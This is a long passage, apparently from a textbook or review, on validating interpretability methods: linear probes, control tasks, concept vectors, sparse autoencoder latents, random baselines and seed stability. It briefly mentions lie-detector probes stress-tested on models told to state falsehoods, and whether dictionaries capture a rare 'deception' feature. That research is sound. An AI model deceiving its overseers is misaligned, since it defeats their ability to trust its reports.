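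Researchers have begun to build these concerns into their tools. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, filters its examples with instructions to accept a list only if the items share a single property, and to be wary of labels such as "things" or "important words". A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends treating every label as a hypothesis and mentions testing whether the same label fits unrelated features equally well. A label as broad as "physical things and places" would fail that test.

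The claim that latent 6510 is active on words that start with S fails on "short", but it can be revised in several ways. "Some words that start with S" is safe, but no missed word could count against it. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" is accurate so far, but it gives no reason to expect the latent to be active on the next S word, and each new failure would extend the list of exceptions. The theory of absorption suggests a better revision, which is that the latent is active on words that start with S unless a more specific latent has taken over the S direction. This explains the known exception, and a researcher can use the dictionary vectors to predict others before looking at latent 6510's activations. The revised claim works as a claim about the sparse autoencoder, but its category is no longer a human concept, because nobody could apply it to a new word without consulting the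 dictionary.

A researcher can instead keep the human concept and change the feature, by counting latent 6510 and the latents that absorb from it as one detector of S words. If she adds a latent for every S word still missed, recall will reach 100 per cent by construction. The combined detector could still fail if she chooses the extra latents using one list of words and measures precision and recall on another.

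## Concepts chosen first and then searched for in the network

The researchers who studied words starting with S chose the concept before they found a feature. Researchers can do this with any concept that people can label. They collect inputs, mark those to which the concept applies, and search the network for a feature that separates the marked inputs from the rest. Because they fix the labels first, they cannot stretch the concept to suit the feature, as Ines did when she extended "harbour" to cover airports. But the search fits the feature to the labels, so some agreement between them is again unsurprising.

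### Training a linear probe

The most common search method is the linear probe. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(v^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

The vector $v$ has one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability that the concept applies. With $y_i = 1$ for examples of the concept and $y_i = 0$ for the others, training looks for the $v$ and $b$ that minimise

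$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] .$$

This loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Each training step adds a small multiple of the average of $(y_i - p_i)\,h_i$ to $v$. A harbour passage with $p = 0.2$ therefore pulls $v$ towards its activation with a weight of $0.8$, and a passage about soup with $p = 0.3$ pushes $v$ away from its activation with a weight of $0.3$. The network does not change. Researchers report the final $v$ as the feature for the concept.

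A perfect score on the training examples is very weak evidence that a probe has found a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a layer of an image classifier, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. The layer had far more than 100 numbers per image, so the probes would probably have done the same with random labels, as with Ines's weighted sums. When the separation is perfect, the loss also has no minimum, because making $v$ longer always lowers it, and different training algorithms can settle on quite different weights.

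Accuracy on new examples is better evidence. It shows that a weighted sum of the layer's numbers carries information about the concept, or about something that tends to occur with it. It does not show that the network uses this information, because the researcher added the probe and nothing in the network receives its output. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing the effect.

### Control tasks

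Results from a powerful probe are also open to doubt, because a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves the whole input, including a task that the network never learned. The non-linear Othello probe is a mild example, since it probably computed the colours of the discs itself by multiplying two other quantities.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. ELMo could not have encoded these tags, so a probe could only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's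 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task, but far better at memorising. Because of this low selectivity, its accuracy cannot rule out that it memorised the real parts of speech, though this does not prove that it did. The larger probe was also more likely than the linear one to tag "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs of "plural" and "name" in the activation and combined them itself.

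Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but they were less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a probe can often use it to predict the word's part of speech.

Random tags are a rather artificial baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" has a single tag throughout a control task, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore simply to memorise each word's tag. A probe that was poor at memorising lists but good at learning rules from context would get a high selectivity, even if it had learned those rules itself rather than finding them in the activations.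 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If two probes are equally accurate, the one that needs more examples or a more complicated rule scores worse.

Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels outscored this control in all 50 cases, by an average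 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. That inference is too strong if the property is closely correlated with another in the data. The control's random tags are unrelated to both properties, so a probe that detects the other property instead will beat the control just as easily.

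### Concept vectors and matched units in image networks

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers and represented a concept such as "striped" by a set of photographs. They trained a linear classifier to tell the network's activations on these photographs from its activations on random ones, and called the classifier's direction $v$ a concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, they then calculated whether moving its activation a tiny distance along $v$ would raise the network's score for "zebra". The result for the whole class was the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

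Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces such a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random photographs for comparison each time. They kept a concept only if a statistical test showed that its average share differed from 0.5, the value for a vector with no consistent effect. They used this test to reject a high score that "dotted" had received for zebras at one layer.

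They also checked the method in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture rather than the caption. The scores for the picture and caption vectors closely tracked this reliance.

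The statistical test guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector can pass it and still represent something other than the intended concept. Anything the chosen photographs have in common will give stable results over 500 runs. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

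In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched units to concepts without training a probe. They gathered images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects. Each unit they studied produces a map of activations over the image. They kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations and scored the overlap between those regions and the marked ones, as in the example of dogs, cats and pets, but using area instead of the number of pictures. They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04.

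To test whether the matches were informative about the units, the researchers took a layer of 256 units and rotated its axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undid it at the next step would give exactly the same outputs. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching axis fell by 80 per cent. If human concepts lay along most directions, the number would have stayed about the same, so the matches were informative about that layer's units.

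The BERT study found no such advantage for neurons over random directions, but its annotators could look for any pattern, whereas Bau and colleagues had fixed their concepts and regions in advance. The kind of network may also matter, since individual neurons don't have a special role in every layer.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit and a concept cover regions of equal size, the regions need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to meet it. Two unrelated regions that each covered 0.5 per cent of the images would have an overlap score of about 0.0025, so a unit at the threshold matches its concept far better than chance, but few people would call it a detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the claim that any given unit detects its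 concept.

### Freiesleben's three assumptions

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) reviewed this kind of evidence and found that researchers were conflating the assumptions that neural networks work well, that they learn human concepts, and that they store these concepts in single units. He thinks the evidence is strong for the first assumption, mixed for the second and weak for the third.

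He cites the success of transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, as evidence that networks learn human concepts. This success shows that networks learn patterns that hold beyond one dataset, but these need not be patterns that people use. Concept activation vectors are more direct evidence. Adversarial examples are evidence against the claim. For example, a network classifies a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. A network that had learned all and only human concepts would not make this mistake.

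"All and only" combines two claims that need different evidence, and a claim that a feature matches one concept requires neither. A network could have every human concept and still rely on others, such as a texture typical of sweaters that people never use to recognise one. The panda is strong evidence against "only", but it is little evidence about which human concepts the network lacks. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and others.

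Freiesleben's doubts about single units rest largely on the results of Network Dissection. Even the best examples in that study reached an overlap of only about 0.3, and in the network that did best, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units in that network matched "airplane", which makes it hard to call any one of them the airplane unit. Freiesleben also sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. Comparing activations with labels cannot establish the second condition.

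These objections apply to claims about neurons, not to the claim that the network represents airplanes along a direction that spans many neurons, which is the kind of claim a probe supports.

### Probes against sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made directions, so a researcher with labelled data can look for a matching latent instead of training a probe on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on only those latents. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

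To avoid picking winners after seeing the results, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and measured it on another. They did this once with the latent-based probes among the candidates and once without. The latent-based probes were chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average score. Including them brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or the classes were very unequal. The latents also did not help when labels were deliberately wrong, a case in which the researchers compared two probes directly.

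Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced an earlier study's finding that latents had a small advantage. When they took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the latent-based probes beat ordinary probes 19.6 per cent of the time if those probes used only the last token, but 8.7 per cent of the time if those probes could also use the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* adds that studies with opposite results also differ in the latents, classifiers and parts of the text they use, so they need not contradict one another.

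Newer work has not reversed the finding. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a recent design clearly beat older sparse autoencoders on one benchmark but only marginally on these 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known true features. Linear probes recovered those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Bad labels in real datasets therefore do not fully explain the shortfall.

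In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found one reason for the gap. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for each property in two language models. Most latents were sensitive to only one property, but each property was spread over many latents. Predicting a property as well as possible usually took about ten latents, and the best single latent was clearly worse than a probe.

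*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, a concept that is linearly separable in the features may not be so in the activations. Linear probes can then fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts and other methods for concepts one already knows. Training fits a probe's direction to the labels, so its success shows that some direction in a large space can match them. A sparse autoencoder is trained without the labels, so it is more surprising if one of its latents matches them well on new examples, even with a lower score. The match is less surprising if someone searched a million latents to find it.

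### Labelled examples that share more than the concept

All these methods get their information about the concept only from the labelled examples. Suppose a researcher looking for a French-text feature collects 100 French passages, all with accented letters, and 100 English passages without any. She finds a feature that is active on 98 of the French passages and one of the English ones. "French text" and "accented letters" both match the feature's activity on 197 of the 200 passages, so no statistical test on these data could favour either.

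She then adds two kinds of counterexample: French sentences without accents (such as "Nous partons demain matin") and English sentences with accents (such as "The café serves a good soufflé").

| Passages | Number | Feature active | "French text" is right | "Accented letters" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, with accents | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| English, without accents | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
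| French, without accents | 20 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| English, with accents | 20 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| All | 240 | 121 | 201 (84%) | 233 (97%) |

The feature tracks accents. The label "French text" still scores 84 per cent overall, because "French text" and "accents" give the same prediction on most of the passages. On the 40 where they differ, "French text" is right four times. She could make these 40 passages only because she can recognise French without consulting the network. They also test only those two labels against each other. A feature for any letter outside the basic English alphabet would give much the same results, and she would need passages in Polish or Greek to rule it out.

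The same thing happens with real features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active on the French phrase. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation.

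Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why accuracy can miss the problem even when the probe does read the right concept. Let $T$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is not, and let $N$ be the same for some other property. Compare the two scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.8\,N .$$

With $s_2$, examples of the concept score 1 or 1.8, and all others score 0 or 0.8. Like the other score, $s_2$ therefore ranks every example of the concept above every other example and gets a perfect AUC. But only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and the concept stays the same.

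Klein used restaurant reviews to measure how much a probe for one concept responds to another that is correlated with it in the training data. He trained probes to detect whether a review praised the service, using reviews whose opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 per cent of the time. He then tested the probes on versions of reviews in which people had rewritten only the comments on the food. In one of his two models, nine probes were almost as accurate as the best one, yet the rewriting changed their service scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Most of this effect disappeared when he trained probes on data in which the two opinions were unrelated.

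The fault lay mainly in the training data rather than in normal language use. Writing in the first person is almost unrelated to whether a product review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two went together, the probes for negative reviews came to rely on the first person. They relied on it more heavily than they relied on words such as "not" when reviews were selected so that those words went with negative reviews.

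Mueller and colleagues note that two perfectly correlated concepts cannot be told apart without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of exceptions can be enough to separate them. In practice, their probes got worse once the correlation in the training data passed about 0.5. In Klein's data, one review in ten was an exception, and the probes still relied on the food comments. A few exceptions add little to a loss averaged over thousands of examples, but they are more useful as a separate test. When Klein chose among probes by their accuracy on the exceptions alone, the average effect of the food comments fell from 69 to 54 per cent of the gap, while AUC fell by about 0.01.

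Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe could recognise a concept without being trained on examples of it. They trained a probe for horses, collected images without horses that it mistook for horses, and used those images as the positive examples for a second probe, which had no horses in any of its training images. Over 148 concepts, probes trained this way were right 74 per cent of the time when recognising the actual concept, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The directions found by the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

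They conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The first probe was trained on images of horses and was used to select the images for the second. Some of the images it mistook for horses may have shown fields and fences, but others may have shown cows, which share many of the features that belong to the concept of a horse. Either way, 81 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence for a horse direction when a probe trained without horses can reach 74 per cent.

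Some researchers now include the counterexamples in their tests. True statements are often also the ones to which a language model assigns higher probability, so *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses test sets that reverse such associations. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one. In others, the character played by the model believes the false statement, or the model is instructed to give it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) addresses the problem when the examples are written, by having the same language model write all the examples for a concept from the same prompt, so that differences in style do not reveal the labels.

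Data from a new source can also expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human grades, the probes averaged 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data, but 0.379 on texts from other collections. The study suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise languages and topics that went with high or low grades. A drop like this shows that something the probes learned did not carry over, but a more specific test is needed to identify it.

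The labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, although its AUC on a standard grammar dataset was only 0.76. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels turned out to be ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the vote contradicted the label for 25 per cent of them. On sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. If the vote was right, a probe that reproduced the dataset's labels perfectly would have misjudged a quarter of the sentences.

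## Comparisons with random features, planted features and repeated runs

When a label predicts a latent's activity on new text, or a latent matches a concept on correctly labelled examples, what we can conclude about the network depends on the score the same procedure would have given if the network had learned nothing. Control tasks address this problem for probes. For sparse autoencoders, researchers replace the learned parts of the dictionary, or of the network itself, with random numbers and repeat the evaluation.

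Random dictionaries can beat guessing simply because they are large. A layer of the model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a given direction and a random one is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, but the closest of 73,728 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.09. A search for "the harbour latent" in such a dictionary will therefore return a latent at least slightly sensitive to harbours. A trained latent's score supports a claim about what the network has learned only to the extent that it exceeds the best random latent's score.

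### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three kinds that could learn only in part:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the dictionary vectors are random and never change. The encoder learns to make the best of them.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the rows of the encoder matrix are random, which largely determines in advance which texts activate each latent. Training sets only the thresholds and the dictionary vectors.
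- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.

They trained all of these on the same 500 million tokens and evaluated them with standard tests. Detection scoring, with 100 passages for each latent, measured interpretability. Trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and the best baseline scored 0.87. Sparse probing measured how accurately the single best latent for each concept classified new texts. Trained dictionaries scored 0.72 and the best baseline scored 0.69. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

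The third test, causal editing, replaces some of the latents' values on the word "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The best baseline scored 0.73 and the trained dictionary 0.72.

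These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on every test. The table shows results for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
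| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries, which is a little too strong. Across two models and several designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The probing result is still damaging, because a dictionary of random vectors scored 0.19 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained dictionary.

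The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its vectors can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within reach of one of these vectors is below $10^{-315}$, but a vector can point partly towards a feature without reaching it. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, and in a space this large almost every direction is nearly at right angles to it. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to the starting value to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely frozen vectors it was about 0.55. Editing seems to depend on learned directions, but a small amount of learning is enough for most of the effect.

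An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5 on the editing test, scoring 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, the test could hardly distinguish any dictionary from a useless one. A baseline there explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary.

Several latents could capture a concept together even if no single latent does. With the best five latents instead of one, trained dictionaries scored 3 to 8 per cent higher than the best baseline, which Korznikov and colleagues regard as a small lead. They also point out that people label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents had meaning only in groups would undermine the main uses of the method.

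Random dictionaries do much worse on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match terms, for example across languages or between medical vocabularies, and compared the trained encoder with a random one of the same size. A rule fixed in advance allowed the paper to keep its title only if the trained encoder was significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 tests. The trained encoder won clearly, and the random one did worse than the raw activations in every test. The comparison was slightly unequal, because the random encoder had one threshold for all its latents while the trained one had a threshold for each.

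### Features planted in artificial data

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so comparing a trained dictionary with random ones cannot show how many of those features it finds. Korznikov and colleagues therefore planted known features in artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, and looked for the dictionary vector closest to each planted feature. The closest of 3,200 random vectors would have a cosine of about a third with a planted feature, so a cosine of 0.8 or more is far above chance.

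In the simpler setting, all the features were equally common. TopK, which keeps exactly the $k$ largest latents, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success means that a lack of information in the data cannot explain why the others failed.

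In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Both figures can be true because some features are active far more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability of being active from the range $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9 per cent of features therefore account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1 per cent. A dictionary could miss the entire rarer half and its reconstruction error would barely change. If "deception" is a rare feature of a real network, a good reconstruction is almost no evidence that the dictionary contains it.

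On real activations, partly frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. This does not follow, because they also argue that these scores cannot show whether a dictionary has found the true features. TopK might recover more of them on real activations too, without the scores showing it.

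Researchers can also use planted features to check whether a benchmark works. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect dictionary, built directly from the planted features, and damaged ones with random or shuffled weights. If a benchmark does not rank the perfect dictionary well above the damaged ones, its scores are weak evidence about dictionaries trained on a real model.

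### Networks that have learned nothing

Another comparison is to train the sparse autoencoder as usual, but on a randomised network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. Another randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the start of the computation. A third used the models' original weights from before training.

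Sparse autoencoders were fitted to trained and randomised versions of each model, and the labels for their features were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower. A further control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that two occurrences of "harbour" had unrelated vectors, and its scores were close to chance.

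This control suggests where the other scores came from. A random network still gives the word "harbour" the same vector each time, and later layers do not erase the difference between that vector and others. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(W \phi_i),$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random layers with such steps kept this sparse structure and might even add to it. They leave open which of these effects matters more in the language models.

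A label for a latent in a random network can therefore be true. A latent that is active only on "quay" will mostly be active in passages about harbours, whether or not the network has been trained. Annotators who read the passages without seeing the activations would confirm this, but they could have found otherwise, so the claim that the latent detects "quay" is informative. That claim is as much about the text and the sparse autoencoder as about the network. The comparison with a random network instead counts against the claim that a high score shows the network has learned something about harbours.

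Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent tied to one token is a poor candidate for a concept that people express in many words. But a wide spread does not prove that a latent is abstract, since the noise control had the widest spread of all.

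The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. Words are rare and often correspond to concepts, so even a random network gets useful categories from text. A list of chess moves, by contrast, has no token for a concept such as a fork, an attack on two pieces at once.

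### Training the same dictionary twice

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and checked whether training produced the same latents. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the latents in two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

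The two runs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent of their 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above chance, since two random dictionaries would share practically none by this standard. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement was higher with longer training, smaller dictionaries and older designs that use a sparsity penalty.

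The latents without a counterpart were harder to label on average, but some had excellent labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was active on single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the dictionary from that other run would have had no reason to suspect that such a latent was possible.

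Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and examined which latents reappeared across runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every other run or in almost none, so the average of about 75 per cent is misleading. Removing the stable latents, those that nearly always reappeared, harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

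The unstable latents were not simply noise. Taken together, they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, and the runs divided it up differently. In three dimensions, one run might learn the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another might learn

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Each set consists of three vectors at right angles that span the whole space. But the highest cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is $2/3$, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no latent in common. If the activations in that region have no preferred axes, neither set is more correct than the other. A claim about the region as a whole could then be true even though no claim about "the feature" in it would hold in a second run.

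Similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when two runs learn nearly the same dictionary, their encoders may activate different latents on the same input.

Good scores do not guarantee repeatability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed almost as well as the full run, but only 2 per cent of the latents matched by Paulo and Belrose's standard. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. These figures may overstate repeatability. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs had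 started from the same random values.

### Is there a correct list of features?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had no similar latent.

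Larger dictionaries are more complete but may be less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no latent for blue.

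To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that the researchers labelled as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts carry information about the whole, but they explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so they may leave out whatever is specific to Einstein.

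Some of these oddities may come from the training objective and reveal nothing about the network. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only when another one is. Human concepts are often related in this way, since every harbour is also a place. Such pairs of latents may be missing from a dictionary because of the objective, and the network could still represent both concepts.

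Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a correct list of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and that any smaller list would sometimes need at least twice as many.

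The coloured shapes do not meet the condition about combinations, so they are not a counterexample, even though the dictionary of nine needs only one latent where the dictionary of six needs two. One vector can stand for both blue and square if they always contribute equally, but if their strengths vary independently, no single vector can represent both a strong blue with a weak square and a weak blue with a strong square. Whether a network has atomic features may therefore depend on how freely its features combine.

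The theory also implies that larger dictionaries should recover more of the same list of features, starting with the most common ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the vectors in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their vectors. The collections shared at most 15 per cent of their principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, so similarity between the collections does not explain the overlap between the dictionaries.

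These results are much better than the earlier work on seeds would suggest, though they come from a different kind of model and compare different things. They are also hard to weigh as a test of the theory, which predicts that many features will persist but does not specify how many, because it contains an unspecified constant. Seventy per cent is encouraging, but it is unclear what percentage would have refuted the theory.

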